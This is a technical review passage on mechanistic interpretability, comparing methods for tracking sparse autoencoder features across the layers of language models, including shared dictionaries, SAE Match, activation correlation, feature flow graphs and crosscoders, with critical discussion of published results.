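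If drift were the main reason, the dictionary should contain many near-copies (latents with similar directions that are active at different layers). Lawson and colleagues looked for these by comparing the directions of all pairs of latents. They also made an artificial dictionary in which every vector had one noisy copy per layer, with a cosine similarity of around 0.5 between copies. The trained dictionaries had far fewer pairs that similar than the artificial one, and only slightly more than a set of random vectors.

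The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbor was 0.28 (74 degrees) in the smallest Pythia model and 0.18 (80 degrees) in the largest one tested. If a feature's direction drifted gradually and the dictionary used a new latent for it at every layer, neighboring copies would have a cosine similarity of 0.87 at Oskin's estimate of 29 degrees per layer. The much lower measured similarities are hard to reconcile with that account.

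The search could not have found copies of a feature whose directions are at right angles to each other, because they look like unrelated latents. Drift could therefore still be the explanation if an MLP cancels a feature and rewrites it along such a direction.

Features do turn over between layers, but maybe not fast enough. In the Llama model mentioned earlier, when a layer removed a noticeable amount of what the previous layer wrote, it typically removed about a fifth. Even if this meant completely erasing a fifth of the new features, most would survive into the next layer.

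TopK could account for many of the rest. If a latent ranks 30th at layer 7 and layer 8 writes three stronger features, the latent drops out of the top 32 and TopK sets its activation to zero, although the feature hasn't changed. This mostly affects weakly active latents, but the variance measure divides each latent's activations by their total, so a token on which the latent barely made the top 32 counts as much as one on which it was the strongest.

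Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs with between 16 and 512 active latents. With more active latents, each latent's activity tended to spread over more layers, as this explanation predicts. But they measured this spread by pooling across tokens, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens on a single token.

Looking at the encoder's output before TopK would be a more direct test. If a latent's value at layer 8 is just below the cutoff, the feature is probably still there, and TopK has set the latent to zero. If the value is already close to zero before TopK, the model has either erased the feature or moved it to another direction.

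### Correcting the coordinates first

Drift that affects all features alike should be correctable, so Lawson and colleagues trained a second version of their SAE on the three smallest Pythia models. They passed each layer's vectors through that layer's tuned lens before the encoder and applied the inverse of the lens after the decoder.

If persistent features had gone undetected because their coordinates differed between layers, latents should now have been active at more layers. Instead, the pooled figure fell to between 37 and 41 percent. The single-token figure rose, and the plots of individual prompts looked slightly more spread out.

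The rise is less encouraging than it seems, because the single-token figure is a share of the pooled variance and goes up whenever the pooled variance goes down. If the pooled figure falls from 60 to 40 percent and the total stays the same, the single-token figure rises by half even if nothing changes on any individual token.

Replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed predictions about half as much as before in the smallest model, but twice as much in the model with 410 million parameters.

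These results count against the simplest version of the drift explanation, in which one known change of coordinates per layer would make latents persist, but they don't rule out drift in general. The tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, and its training also favors leaving vectors unchanged. Training therefore doesn't push the lens to realign a feature that doesn't affect the next token, even if that feature's direction has changed a lot. The lens also can't restore a feature that the model has erased or that TopK has cut off.

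### Later shared dictionaries

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shared dictionary but adds a router, a small component that uses the sum of a token's vectors from nine middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B to pick one layer. The shared SAE encodes only that layer's vector. It produced more than 4,000 interpretable latents, compared with more than 3,000 for a TopK SAE trained on one layer. GPT-4o rated the shared SAE's latents as easier to interpret, with scores above 4.4 out of 5, while the single-layer SAE's scores fell from just over 4 to about 3.7 as more latents were active.

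Much of this improvement may come from training on several layers rather than from the router. When Shi and colleagues replaced the router with random choice, the latents still got higher ratings than those of the single-layer SAE, and at some sparsity levels there were more of them than with the router. Random choice is close to Lawson's design, except that it trains on only one layer per token. The ratings come from samples of 100 latents per SAE, so small differences mean little.

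The router can't show whether features persist from layer to layer, because the SAE never encodes the same token at two layers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not yet optimized for finding features that span layers. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compares another multi-layer design with the router and a crosscoder on the same nine layers. Neither paper uses Lawson's SAE as a baseline.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) report a less favorable result in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. One of their baselines used the same encoder at every layer but a separate decoder for each. Of the eight methods they compared on eight language models, this baseline distorted the models' output distributions the most.

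The shared encoder also gave less clear links between neighboring layers than separate SAEs did. Kaneko and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the next layer's encoder directions to estimate how strongly that latent would activate each latent in the next layer. In GPT-2 small, the five strongest links made up 18.5 percent of the total with the shared encoder and 20.6 percent with separate SAEs. They conclude that numbering latents the same way at every layer is not enough to recover meaningful relationships between layers.

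This warning is reasonable, but the baseline doesn't test the multi-layer SAE. It lets a latent's output direction change across layers while keeping its input direction fixed, which is awkward if both change together. Its single encoder also has to cover all the layers with only as many latents as each separate SAE has for one layer.

In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) fitted a shared dictionary to four blocks of SDXL, an image generator that turns noise into a picture over 50 steps. The dictionary represents what each block adds to its input, not the running total. A small learned adapter adjusts the vectors from each block before they reach the shared encoder. It does a similar job to the tuned lens, but is trained together with the dictionary.

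The shared dictionary's average FVU was 0.40, compared with 0.49 for four separate SAEs. The comparison isn't matched, because the separate SAEs came from earlier work on a one-step version of the model. When Lei and Yao removed the per-block adapters and retrained, many of the latents became redundant, and the effective number of independent directions in the dictionary fell from 433 to 187.

Even with the adapters, different latents often represented the same object in different blocks. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, a prominent latent in the earliest block faded while another latent in a later block grew stronger. This happened even though the training loss included a term that pushed the blocks toward similar average activations.

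## A separate dictionary for each layer, matched afterwards

Giving each layer its own dictionary is the simplest way to let a feature's direction change with depth. This requires no assumptions about how the layers relate, and researchers can choose each SAE's size and sparsity to suit its layer.

Because the SAEs don't depend on each other, a lab can train them in parallel, retrain one without retraining the others, and release them as a set. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, has separate SAEs for every layer and sublayer of the Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope has 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Shi and colleagues, who developed the router design, object that a full set takes a lot of compute to train and often learns redundant features, as in the thirteen-latent example.

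Separate training also means that researchers have to work out after training which latents in different layers represent the same feature. The Gemma Scope SAEs in the studies below have 16,384 latents each, so there are 268 million possible pairs between two neighboring layers.

### SAE Match

The method in *Mechanistic Permutability*, called SAE Match, starts from the idea that two layers have similar features in a different order. It looks for a permutation π, which assigns each latent i in one layer exactly one latent π(i) in the other. The best permutation minimizes the total squared distance between the paired weights. For the decoder directions d and d′ of the two layers, this total is

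Σᵢ ‖d(i) − d′(π(i))‖²

Standard algorithms can solve this kind of assignment problem using only the SAEs' weights and no text. If every direction has length 1, each term equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the best permutation is the one with the highest total cosine similarity. SAE Match normally uses both the encoder and decoder weights. In a test on layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2, matching with the decoder weights alone worked about as well as using both, but matching with the encoder weights alone worked poorly.

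The Gemma Scope SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold θ. Before matching, SAE Match *folds* these thresholds into the weights. For each latent, it multiplies the decoder direction by θ and divides the encoder direction and offset by θ. The SAE's output stays the same, but every threshold is now 1, and the length of each decoder direction equals the size of the smallest contribution its latent makes when on. Balagansky and colleagues found that the thresholds grow with depth, along with the norm of the residual stream, and argue that folding improves the matches by accounting for this growth.

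The algebra suggests a different reason, at least for the decoder weights. With folding, the total distance becomes

Σᵢ θ(i)² + Σⱼ θ′(j)² − 2 Σᵢ θ(i) θ′(π(i)) cos(d(i), d′(π(i)))

The first two sums are the same for every permutation, so only the third affects which one is chosen. Doubling every threshold in the second layer doubles the third sum for all permutations, so the choice stays the same. The improvement in decoder matches therefore can't come from growth that affects a whole layer equally. Folding gives more weight to latents with high thresholds and tends to pair them with each other.

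Balagansky and colleagues graded the matches in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, using descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalog of SAE latents with machine-written labels. A language model compared the two descriptions in each pair and graded them as the same, possibly the same, or different. Folding raised the grades, but almost no pairs counted as the same before about layer 10, even with folding. The number rose after that.

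Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame uneven sparsity. The SAEs for layers 0 to 4 have L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125, and a dictionary that uses 141 latents per token probably divides the activations differently from one that uses 59. When they chose SAEs with more even L0 values, the matched latents reconstructed the next layer better. However, L0 stays between 68 and 77 from layers 5 to 10, where the language model still found almost no good matches, so uneven sparsity can explain the poor matches in at most the first few layers. Poor descriptions may explain some of the rest. In the early layers, matched latents were still sometimes active together, and *Mechanistic Permutability* suggests that latents there may have more mixed meanings, which are hard to describe.

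Another test used the matches to skip a layer. The earlier layer's SAE encoded the residual stream, the permutation mapped its latents to their matches in the next layer's SAE, and that SAE decoded them. From layer 10 onward, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But decoding with the earlier layer's own decoder, without any matching, worked just as well, so the result mostly reflects the similarity of neighboring layers.

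### Matches over longer distances

Matching every pair of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers directly would take 325 searches. SAE Match can also match only neighboring layers and chain the results, which takes 25. If latent 5 at layer 10 matches latent 812 at layer 11, which matches latent 40 at layer 12, the chain links latent 5 to latent 40. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, Balagansky and colleagues found that the similarity between matched latents' descriptions declined gradually but remained noticeable for about five layers. Chained matches were adequate for nearby layers but worse than direct matches for more distant ones.

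Errors accumulate when features are matched through a chain of adjacent layers. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, tested SAE Match on GPT-2 and had a language model judge 100 pairs at each distance. It judged 55.6 percent of pairs similar between layers 5 and 6. If each of the six steps from layer 5 to layer 11 did equally well, with independent errors, about 3 percent of the chains would be correct at every step. The measured share was 6.8 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for direct matching. A direct match can recover a feature that the chain lost at a layer in between.

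Cao and colleagues also propose their own method. They take the tokens that activate each latent most strongly and look up those tokens' vectors at one common layer. They then compare two latents by the Wasserstein distance between their sets of vectors, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. Two latents can therefore be close without sharing a direction or even having exactly the same top tokens.

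| Layers | Wasserstein distance | Highest decoder cosine | SAE Match, direct | SAE Match, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 to 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% | – |
| GPT-2, 5 to 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-2, 0 to 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 to 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 to 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 to 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 5.2% |

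The large advantage in Gemma needs some caution. The Gemma SAEs describe MLP outputs, which contain only what one layer adds, so there is little reason to expect the same direction to recur at the next layer. The GPT-2 SAEs describe the residual stream, and the three direct methods are much closer there. The evaluation also gives the Wasserstein method an advantage, because the judge compares descriptions written from each latent's active tokens, the same information the method uses to make its matches. In a second test, Cao and colleagues replaced latents with their matches and measured the model's prediction loss. The differences were tiny in Gemma, and direct SAE Match had the lowest loss between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2.

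### What a permutation leaves out

A permutation gives every latent exactly one partner, so it cannot represent a feature that a layer has just computed or erased. The leftover latents are paired with each other instead. A large distance between two paired latents suggests that they may be a false match, but Balagansky and colleagues found that typical distances differ from one pair of layers to another, so a single cutoff won't work for the whole model.

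A permutation also can't represent a feature that splits or merges between layers. In GPT-2 small, Lerner and colleagues found a latent at layer 2 that is active on the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a latent at layer 4 that specializes in evidence in court. If layer 4 also has latents for the other uses, a permutation can match the general latent to only one of the specialized latents and must match the rest to unrelated ones. *Mechanistic Permutability* acknowledges that some features don't match one to one.

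Alternatively, one latent can be matched partly to each of several others. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) give each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation. They then distribute this weight over the other SAE's latents, with a larger penalty for sending it to latents that have a different activation pattern. If a latent splits into four narrower ones with equal shares of its weight, the method sends a quarter to each. The similarity between the original latent's activations and those of each part is √(1/4), or 0.5, so each part would fall below a matching threshold of 0.7, even though the second SAE has lost nothing. Suvorikova and colleagues designed the method for two SAEs at the same layer, but the version based on activations requires only that both SAEs process the same tokens, so it should also work between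 layers.

They also prove that even when two SAEs reconstruct their input perfectly, two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together.

### Matching by activation

Lerner and colleagues matched latents by their activations instead. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and computed the correlation between each of a layer's 24,576 latents and every latent in the next layer. They treated a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. One latent for the word "panic" passed through from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step.

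At each layer, more than half of the latents had no partner that passed this test, and in the later layers the share rose to 80 percent. The cutoff is strict. The researchers chose it by judging whether the descriptions of pairs near a trial value meant the same thing, and adjusting the value. The trend is the reverse of the one in Gemma 2, where SAE Match found good matches mainly in the later layers. The models, SAEs and tests all differ, so it is hard to know which explains the reversal.

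Activation data can suggest relationships that a permutation can't. Lerner and colleagues measured how often an earlier latent is active when a later one is, which they call necessity. A layer 2 latent for Estonia has a necessity of at least 0.999 with two layer 1 latents, one for the Baltic region and one for names connected with Estonia, so both are almost always active when the Estonia latent is. The researchers describe this as something like an AND gate, but an AND gate would also require the later latent to be active whenever both earlier ones are, which necessity doesn't measure.

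A latent might have no partner because the next layer's SAE failed to learn its feature, even though the layer still has it. The feature would then be part of that SAE's reconstruction error. Lerner and colleagues looked for the directions of vanished latents in this error and found no sign of them. They concluded that the features probably no longer exist in the next layer, perhaps because they split or merged. This rules out the simplest failure, in which a feature keeps its direction and the SAE misses it, but the search would not find a feature whose direction had changed between layers.

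They also set individual latents to zero and measured the change in latents at the next layer. The average effect was larger for more strongly correlated pairs, but the relationship was weak. Zeroing one latent at a time can also miss a real cause, because a second latent with the same effect may keep the later one active.

### Feature flow graphs

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, went back to comparing directions but gave up the one-to-one rule. They start from a latent in the residual stream after a layer and search for its most similar decoder direction in three places: the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. Several later latents can share the same predecessor. The three cosine similarities suggest where the feature came from:

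- If only the earlier stream has a close match, the layer probably passed the feature on.
- If the earlier stream and a sublayer both have one, the sublayer probably processed an existing feature.
- If only a sublayer has one, the feature may be new.
- If there is no close match anywhere, cosine similarity can't explain the feature.

Repeating the search from layer to layer produces a *flow graph* for the feature. In Gemma 2 2B, many active latents in layers 0 to 5 had no active predecessor. After layer 18, fewer latents came from the MLP alone and more came from the earlier stream, which suggests the last layers create fewer new features.

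To test for a causal link, Laptev and colleagues removed a predecessor's contribution on a single token and measured whether the later latent switched off. Removing the most similar predecessor switched it off much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar. For predecessors in the residual stream, some of this effect is almost automatic, because when two latents have nearly the same direction, subtracting it from the stream removes much of what the later latent's encoder responds to. The test confirms that the directions overlap, but it is weak evidence about what the layer computes.

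The flow graphs can also be used for *steering*, which means changing a model's output by strengthening or weakening chosen latents. To stop the model from writing about science, Laptev and colleagues chose ten latents for scientific concepts, traced their flow graphs, and weakened the related latents at many layers. They scored the results by how completely the topic disappeared and how coherent the text remained. This method had a better combined score than weakening only the original ten latents, and the score depended less on the strength of the intervention. Small changes at many layers may disturb the model less than a large change at one.

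Promoting a topic worked less well, because strengthening latents across layers brought out the topic more but often made the text less coherent. It is unclear how much of the benefit in the suppression test came from the matching. The flow graphs provided more latents to weaken, and the researchers kept only those whose descriptions fit the topic, so a larger set of topic-related latents chosen without flow graphs might have worked as well.

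### How layers make new features

Cosine similarity looks for one predecessor at a time, but a layer may combine an existing feature with something new. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied combinations of three latents:

s + u → t

Here s is a *state* latent in the residual stream before the layer, u is an *update* latent in the layer's MLP output, and t is a *target* latent in the residual stream after the layer. They trained one SAE for each of these three positions around layer 8 of Pythia-160M and ran 20 million tokens through the model.

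To find candidates, they calculated how much stronger t is when s and u are both active than the separate effects of s and u would predict:

E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]

Here E[t | s, u] is t's average activation on tokens where s and u are both active. They divided the result by t's standard deviation and filtered out rare combinations, which left 262,735 triples. For each triple, they subtracted u's contribution from the MLP output on the tokens where s and u were both active, and measured the change in t. They called the effect strong if t changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

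| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | All | The 30,000 ranked highest |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The two cosines compare t's decoder direction with those of s and u. In Pythia, a rule that required t to have a cosine of at least 0.7 with s or u would miss 88 percent of the strong effects. Still, 70.2 percent of the triples in which u and t had a cosine of at least 0.7 had a strong effect, compared with 14.5 percent of all triples. In Gemma, the 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between u and t included 68.2 percent of the strong effects found in the tested set, while the 30,000 with the highest cosine between s and t included only 13.8 percent.

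Some misses follow from the geometry. If t's direction is an equal mixture of two directions at right angles, its cosine with each is 0.71, just above the cutoff. If it is an equal mixture of three directions at right angles to each other, its cosine with each is 0.58, which is below the cutoff.

The 88 percent figure probably exaggerates the problem. It counts triples, so one update latent that strongly affects one target can appear many times, once for each state latent that is often active with it. The definition of a strong effect may also be lenient. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, as the formula suggests, a latent that is active on one token in a thousand, always at the same strength, has a standard deviation of about 3 percent of that strength. A drop of about 6 percent would then count as strong.

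The main ablation removes only u, so it also doesn't show what role s plays. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed s and measured the effect on u, which was strong in 91.9 percent of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. This suggests that the MLP often depends on the state latent when it writes its update, but the experiment doesn't test whether s and u jointly produce t.

This study is about how a layer creates or changes features, not whether they persist. Its candidates are combinations in which the MLP seems to alter the target, so a feature that passes through the layer unchanged is unlikely to be among them. The results show that a flow graph built from cosine similarity alone is a poor guide to where new features come from, but they don't show that cosine similarity misses 88 percent of persistent features.

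### Which features persist

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared the Neuronpedia descriptions of matched latents in GPT-2 small to see whether latents with similar directions also had similar meanings. They scored each pair's persistence by how far the similarity between its directions exceeded that of random vectors. The average similarity between descriptions was 0.682 for the most persistent pairs and 0.157 for the least persistent. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32.

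On inspection, the most persistent pairs in GPT-2 were overwhelmingly latents for a single token, such as the names "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott" at layers 5 and 6. These are the easiest latents to match, because the token doesn't change as it moves through the model, and a labeling program will describe a latent for "Scott" in nearly the same words at both layers. The result is therefore weak evidence that more abstract features keep their meaning.

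The term "single-token" is also loose here. Cho and colleagues' formal test requires one word to dominate a latent's strongest activations. Only 364 latents in GPT-2 small pass it, of which 331 are at layer 0 and two each are at layers 5 and 6. The claim about the persistent pairs is therefore based on reading examples.

Measured persistence also depends heavily on the test. In this study, with a cosine cutoff of only 0.3, 86.8 percent of the latents at layer 0 had no match at layer 1, but 60 to 70 percent of latents persisted in later layers. Lerner and colleagues applied a correlation test to the same SAEs and found that only about 20 percent passed through in the later layers. The sharp break after layer 0 makes sense because these SAEs take the residual stream before each layer as input, so the first SAE receives only the token's starting vector, before any attention or MLP has changed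 it.

### When the mismatch comes from the SAE

Some latents lack a match only because SAE training is random. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this effect by training two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the same MLP in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same text in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

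Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. For larger SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Even with nine SAEs trained on the same Pythia MLP, about 35 percent of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so an SAE can miss an interpretable feature by chance.

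The match rate between two SAEs trained on the same layer gives a baseline for matches between layers. Suppose the same test matched 30 percent of latents between two neighboring layers. If only 42 percent would match when the features did not change, and if an SAE is equally likely to learn persistent and non-persistent features, then about 30/42, or 71 percent, of the features persisted, rather than 30 percent. The second assumption is doubtful, since frequently active latents tend to be more stable across seeds and may also persist more. Training a second SAE at each layer would at least show how many matches to expect when nothing changes.

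The baseline varies with the type of SAE and the layer. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement after longer training and less in larger dictionaries. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, so seed instability may explain less of the turnover that Lerner and colleagues found with their ReLU SAEs. Agreement was lower in the early layers and the last one. A lack of matches at those depths, as in the first ten layers of Gemma 2, could therefore come partly from the SAEs.

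Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, and they think SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this. The shared seed may lead neighboring SAEs to divide similar activations in similar ways. That would help researchers who only want consistent labels, but it could make the model's features look more persistent than they would with SAEs trained from different seeds. Balagansky and colleagues found much larger distances when they paired latents by number without searching for a permutation, so the shared seed did not simply keep each latent at the same position in the list. The flow graphs for Gemma 2 also use these SAEs.

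Two latents that pass a matching test may still not be interchangeable. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent from a vision model, then separately removed its match from an SAE trained on the same layer with a different seed. A pair passed this ablation test if the difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. At layer 6 of the image model DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 failed.

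Li could predict the outcome better by comparing what the two latents add to the layer's activations, which depends on their directions and on when and how strongly they are active. If two latents are always active together at equal strength and have a decoder cosine of 0.7, the squared difference between their contributions is still 60 percent of the squared size of either one. The cosine has to be 0.875 to bring this down to 25 percent.

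Splitting explained few of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each latent's effect with a combination of up to eight latents from the other SAE, and with a weighted sum of all of them. In the setting where single matches did best, 1,790 of 2,560 pairs passed with one latent, 1,795 with up to eight, and 1,852 with the weighted sum. These experiments compared SAEs at the same layer of image models. If the results carry over to language models, more flexible matching will recover only some of the missing links, because the second SAE often has no good substitute for the latent, even when its latents are combined.

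## Crosscoders: one activation, a different direction at each layer

A crosscoder removes the need to match latents across layers after training, because it has a single list of latents for all the layers it covers. For example, latent 812 at layer 6 is also latent 812 at layer 7. Random starting weights still affect which latents the crosscoder learns, but they can't give two layers different lists of latents.

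Lindsey and colleagues define the basic version with two equations. Let x(ℓ) be a token's vector at layer ℓ. Latent i has a separate encoder direction eᵢ(ℓ) for each layer, and its activation is

fᵢ = ReLU(Σℓ eᵢ(ℓ) · x(ℓ) + bᵢ)

Every layer contributes one number to the sum, and the latent turns on if the total, including the offset bᵢ, is above zero. Each latent also has a decoder direction dᵢ(ℓ) for each layer, and the crosscoder rebuilds every layer from the same activations:

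x̂(ℓ) = c(ℓ) + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(ℓ)

Summing the layers' contributions gives the same result as concatenating the vectors and running one encoder over them, a design that Lawson and colleagues tried and abandoned.

### A feature that turns, and one that disappears

Suppose a model has three layers and its vectors have two numbers each. On some token, a feature has strength 2, and the model rotates its direction from (1, 0) at layer 1 to (0.6, 0.8) at layer 2 and (0, 1) at layer 3. No other feature is active. A crosscoder could have a latent with these three vectors as its decoder directions, one third of each vector as its encoder directions, and an offset of zero.

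Each layer then contributes 2/3 to the sum, and the latent's activation is 2. Multiplying the three decoder directions by 2 gives (2, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (0, 2), which are exactly the original vectors. The directions at layers 1 and 3 are at right angles, so a multi-layer SAE would need at least two latents to reconstruct these vectors.

If layer 3 erases the feature on another token, layers 1 and 2 still contribute 2/3 each, so the activation is 1.33. The crosscoder then rebuilds the feature with strength 1.33 at all three layers, but the true strengths are 2, 2 and 0. This activation minimizes the squared error, but the error is still a third of the total squared length. To reduce it further, the crosscoder needs another latent, for example one for layers 1 and 2 and one for layer 3, which would make the single feature look like two.

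### Two ways to penalize a latent

An SAE's sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder direction. A crosscoder latent has many decoder directions, and there are two natural ways to combine their lengths. Lindsey and colleagues add them up, which makes the loss

loss = Σℓ ‖x(ℓ) − x̂(ℓ)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (Σℓ ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖)

The alternative is to treat all of a latent's decoder directions as one long vector and use its length:

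√(Σℓ ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖²)

Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the sum to this joint norm, although the joint norm may seem more natural because the crosscoder is in effect an SAE on one long vector.

The sum allows a fair comparison with separate SAEs. Suppose a feature is equally strong at 18 layers, with a decoder length of 1 at each. Separate SAEs would need 18 latents, with a total penalty of 18 per unit of activation. A single crosscoder latent also has a penalty of 18 under the sum, but only √18, or about 4.2, under the joint norm. The joint norm would therefore lower the crosscoder's loss just for spreading its latents over many layers.

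The sum also makes it easier to find latents that belong to particular layers. Suppose a latent has a decoder length of 1 at layer 5. Adding a length of 0.1 at layer 6 raises the sum from 1 to 1.1, but raises the joint norm only from 1 to 1.005. Under the joint norm, a small contribution to an extra layer adds almost nothing to the penalty, so training does little to keep a latent out of any layer.

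The evidence for this second reason comes from comparing models rather than layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Between four and five thousand latents were specific to each model. In their experience, the sum finds both shared and model-specific latents, while the joint norm tends to find only shared ones. But in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active on many tokens and to have mixed meanings. If the same happens between layers, a latent that appears at only one layer could be an artifact of the penalty.

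The joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents across the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues recommend it when researchers don't need layer-specific latents or a comparison with SAEs.

Some later crosscoders use BatchTopK instead of either penalty. BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in a batch of tokens, so that an average of k latents are active per token. A latent counts once toward this average whether it writes to one layer or all of them, so nothing discourages it from writing to many layers.

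### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether layers share enough structure to justify a crosscoder. They trained a single crosscoder on the residual streams of all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs, using the summed penalty and the same λ for both. They rescaled each layer's activations so that every layer mattered about equally, and they searched for the best number of latents and training steps for each compute budget.

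Training a crosscoder on 18 layers takes about 18 times as much compute as training a separate SAE on each layer, if both designs use the same text and have 180,000 latents in total (10,000 per SAE). This is because each crosscoder latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction for every layer, while each SAE latent has only one of each.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs. In large training runs, it needed about twice as much compute as they did to reach the same loss. Both results are consistent with the crosscoder needing roughly a ninth as many latents for a given loss, since each one takes 18 times as much compute to train. *Crosscoder*, a set of informal notes on the experiment, gives a similar figure of about an eighth. The layers must therefore share a lot of structure, because a crosscoder that found no shared structure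 would need as many latents as the SAEs.

The crosscoder has its largest advantage in L0. Lindsey and colleagues compared the total number of active latents across all 18 SAEs with the number active in the crosscoder. At a similar reconstruction error, the crosscoder used 15 to 40 times fewer, according to the same informal notes. Even if the SAEs duplicate every feature at all 18 layers, merging the copies reduces the count only by a factor of 18, which can't explain the upper part of that range. If the notes are right, the crosscoder must sometimes also describe individual layers with fewer latents than the SAEs use.

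This comparison counts a crosscoder latent once, even though that latent writes a vector to each of the 18 layers. In the river-bank example, the ideal crosscoder's three latents make thirteen contributions to the five layers. The summed penalty includes all thirteen, and by that measure the crosscoder uses fewer latents but more compute.

Which count is better depends on its purpose. The directions are fixed after training, so anyone who has the dictionary needs only three numbers to describe the token at all five layers. Counting three latents therefore gives a shorter list of what is active on a prompt. It is a less reliable measure of the work needed to understand the latents, because a latent whose direction changes may need a separate interpretation at each layer.

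A crosscoder can also lower its L0 by merging different features that occur together. If a model computes one feature at layer 4 and an unrelated one at layer 14 on exactly the same tokens, one latent can represent both by using a different direction at each layer. This reduces L0 from 2 to 1 but makes the dictionary harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues had the impression that crosscoder latents were about as easy to interpret as SAE latents, but they did not test this systematically.

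### Results from other models

A crosscoder with a limited number of active latents can reconstruct the layers worse than separate SAEs do. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained standard crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents, with an average of 64 active per token. In Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder explained 78 percent of the variance and separate SAEs explained 87 percent. In GPT-2 small, the figures were 87 and 93 percent. In two Pythia models, the gap was less than one percentage point, but the crosscoder's mean squared error was still at least 40 percent higher than that of the SAEs.

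These results are consistent with the 18-layer experiment. Demou and colleagues trained the SAEs with the same settings as the crosscoder, which apparently means 64 active latents for each layer, or 512 in total. The crosscoder had to describe all eight layers with 64. The experiment shows that the layers have too little in common for 64 active latents to describe all eight as well as separate SAEs do with 64 each.

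Averages over layers can also hide a poor reconstruction at some of them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a crosscoder trained at 17 positions before and after the attention and MLP steps of a small story-writing model. Its reconstruction avoided over 90 percent of the harm from deleting the MLP's contribution in the first layer, but this fell to 13 percent in the last. The dictionary had only 1,536 latents, so a larger one might do better in the late layers.

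Kaneko and colleagues found clearer links between neighboring layers with crosscoders than with separate SAEs in all eight language models they tested. In Gemma 2 2B, each latent's five strongest links made up 39.1 percent of the total with crosscoders and 23.8 percent with separate SAEs. Part of this advantage may come from latents' links to themselves. If a crosscoder latent keeps roughly the same direction from one layer to the next, its decoder at the first layer will match its encoder at the second, creating a strong link that isn't evidence of computation.

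Crosscoders were also better for steering. Kaneko and colleagues adjusted every method to change the model's output distribution by the same amount, then measured how much each one shifted the sentiment of the generated text. In GPT-2 small, the crosscoder changed the probability of positive sentiment by 0.149 on average and the separate SAEs by 0.124. The crosscoder also had the larger effect in the other seven models.

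### How latents change with depth

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the length of each latent's decoder direction against depth in their 18-layer crosscoder. In a random sample of 50, most latents were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it. Some dropped off suddenly, but many faded gradually, and many had decoder directions of substantial length at most or all of the layers.

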